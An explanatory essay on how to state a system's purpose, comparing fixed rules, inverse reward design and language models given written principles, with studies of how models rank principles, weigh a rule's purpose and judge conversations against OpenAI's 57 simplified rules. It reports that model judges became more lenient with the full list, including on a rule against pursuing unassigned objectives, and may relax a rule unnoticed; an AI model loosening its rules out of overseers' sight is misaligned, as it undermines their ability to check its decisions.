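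Listing many possible objectives is easier than picking the right one, so the method does make the designer's job easier. But a longer list makes a worst-case planner more cautious, because an option may score badly under any of the added objectives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate objectives can take a different form from the reward function the designer wrote, provided that one can assign them starting probabilities and feasibly update these. Both steps are hard for a purpose such as fair treatment.

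The system also needs some sign that a case is new. Lava gave unusual readings, but if the application form has no field for vouchers, the woman's file looks like that of anyone else with the same credit history.

Inverse reward design would probably not fix the boiler model, which has a different problem. The method assumes that the written objective worked well in the setting its designer had in mind. The council always intended its model for older tenants, but repeat calls were always a poor measure of the danger those tenants faced. The method allows for random mistakes in writing an objective, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic ones like this for future research.

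### Stating the purpose in words

The council could instead describe its purpose to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The council might tell the model to send an engineer today to anyone the cold could seriously harm, and give it a transcript of each tenant's call. The model's training text includes a great deal about frail relatives, cold flats and people who apologise for being a bother, which is some of the outside knowledge that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought a machine would need.

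Companies that build language models face the same choice between rules and judgement when they decide how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which guides the training of its model Claude, distinguishes between clear rules and good judgement applied in context. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it now gives reasons as well, because it wants models to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically. It accepts that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

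OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a more rule-like structure. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having clearer headings for its rules and an explicit hierarchy, in which lower rules may not override "root"-level rules. The paper's simplified version of the Model Spec contains 57 rules, from being warm to helping prevent imminent harm.

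Both companies combine rules with judgement. One of OpenAI's rules is to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, which takes judgement. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany notes that Anthropic's document contains some absolute prohibitions, definitions and ranked priorities. He considers it a real contribution to transparency, although many parts set out broad principles rather than clear-cut rules.

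### What people and models do when principles conflict

A written principle such as "be helpful" leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and models use that discretion. The researchers took two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the kind of choice developers use to train models. For each pair, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o assess which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured.

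In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted. For example, telling someone to take an aspirin may be more helpful, but telling them to see a doctor fits better with a principle of referring people to experts. In the remaining pairs, either all the principles were neutral between the two answers, or those that weren't neutral all supported the same one.

The researchers counted a choice as arbitrary if it went against principles that all supported a different choice. When principles conflicted, they calculated how often each person or model sided with one principle over another, and used this to rank the principles. They compared each model's ranking with people's. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a 35% difference between two rankings means that about 74 pairs are in the opposite order.

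| | Arbitrary choices, Anthropic data | Arbitrary choices, PKU data | Difference from people's ranking, Anthropic data | Difference from people's ranking, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, after further training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |

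GPT-4o's low rate of arbitrary choices means little, because the researchers compared its choices with its own reading of the principles. "Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for some of the human choices, since the people who made them were not working from these 21 principles. Someone who went against all 21 may have noticed something that none of them covers.

The differences in ranking are more informative. In the Anthropic data, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The large commercial models gave high priority to supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but the differences show that two decision-makers can work from the same list and prioritize differently.

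Stating a purpose in words doesn't remove the objective, because developers still train language models to increase a reward. Buyl and colleagues trained *reward models*, which score answers, on people's choices. These ranked the principles much as people did, differing by 14% to 21%. But when the researchers used reward models to train two language models, the language models differed from people by 44% to 71%, no better than before. The model that makes the decisions may therefore not learn what a company teaches its reward model.

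### Letter and purpose

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this failed.

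Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, judges gave inconsistent answers about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models were consistent and made none. Posner suggested that this could also be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

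These results don't show that language models ignore what a rule is for, because sympathy for a defendant has little to do with a rule's purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tests the effect of purpose directly. One of its stories is about a flat where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the visitor had broken the rule.

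In the first experiment, wording and purpose both affected the answers of 115 people and all four language models. To check that the models were not repeating published results, the researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training cutoff. People and every model gave slightly less weight to the wording in these stories. Ratings from four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also correlated strongly with people's (median 0.91).

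A revision of August 2026 adds tests that vary how much a model reasons before it answers. This made no detectable difference for most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to purpose when they reasoned for longer. Someone who reduced the amount of reasoning to save money could therefore change how the system applies a rule.

An irrelevant sentence could also change the results. Some prompts included an instruction to answer within four seconds, and others an instruction to reflect for fifteen, but neither changed the computing time. When a character had violated only the wording of a rule, Gemini Pro 1.5 counted this as breaking the rule 54% of the time with the four-second instruction and 70% with the fifteen-second one. The instructions did not affect GPT-4o or Llama 3.2.

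So there is good evidence that language models can take a rule's purpose into account, at least when the rule is simple and its purpose is explicit. It would be harder to work out from a short, apologetic call that a tenant is in danger. The experiments also measured agreement with ordinary people, who may be wrong. They covered only whether someone had broken a rule, not whether anyone should enforce it.

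### One rule among fifty-seven

Real instructions contain many rules, and a model may apply a rule differently when it appears with others. Liao and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations with chatbots. The models checked each conversation for violations of the 57 simplified rules, first one rule at a time and then all together.

The results differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and the model was almost always more lenient when it had the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted this as a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it had all 57 rules. All six models were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against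 pursuing unassigned objectives when they had the full list.

The researchers also counted how often a model's answer for the full list contradicted its answers for the separate rules, for example by finding no violation after finding at least one. This rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of the increase may occur because more rules give more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time for each rule, independently, it would report at least one in about 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. The results for individual rules are therefore better evidence that context matters.

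Reading a rule in context can be reasonable, since lawyers also interpret each part of a statute in light of the rest. But a court usually has to explain how it reconciled two provisions, while a model may relax a rule without anyone noticing. Requiring a separate verdict on every rule made three of the models more consistent and two less consistent. Further training reduced one model's inconsistency from 71% to 38%.

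Rewriting the rules also helped. Liao and colleagues used a program to produce two clearer versions that added explicit priorities and exemptions. These made the results consistent in about a fifth of the conversations and inconsistent in another 4%. The gain came from specifying more in advance, which a statement of purpose was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a better fit costs

A language model given the council's purpose could respond to facts that the boiler model had no field for, such as a power cut or a tenant who can't afford to run her heater. But tenants could not work out in advance whether they would get an engineer, which they could do under a rule based on age.

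A single model might treat tenants more consistently than a group of dispatchers would, since Nunes and colleagues found less variation among a model's answers than among people's. It would still be less consistent than a fixed rule. If the model recommended a visit in 90 out of 100 runs on the same report, two tenants with identical reports would get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Developers can reduce this randomness, but not the effect of one tenant describing the same cold flat more dramatically than another.

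American judges who have consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of words face similar problems. One judge asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters argue that models are more consistent than judges who choose their own dictionaries, while critics doubt the models' reliability. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed, but can still give implausible yes-or-no answers. Curl, Henderson and colleagues object in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (2025) that private interests shape the models. A council that gave a model its purpose would also rely on a company's idea of what counts as serious harm.

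A language model is also harder to audit. Anyone can recalculate a defendant's score on the Public Safety Assessment by hand, because its points are public. To audit a language model, the council would have to run it on thousands of old reports, change one detail at a time, such as a tenant's name or spelling, and see which decisions changed. It would need to repeat this whenever the supplier updated the model. The model's own explanations would be a poor substitute because, as Posner points out, the reasons it gives may not be what led to the decision.

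The council could limit these losses by keeping the simple rule about age, babies and serious illness as a minimum, and letting the language model only suggest additional same-day visits for a dispatcher to approve. No one would lose a guaranteed visit because of how she described her flat. But with a fixed number of engineers, each additional visit would make someone outside the guarantee wait longer, so the council would have to check whether the model was choosing the right people.
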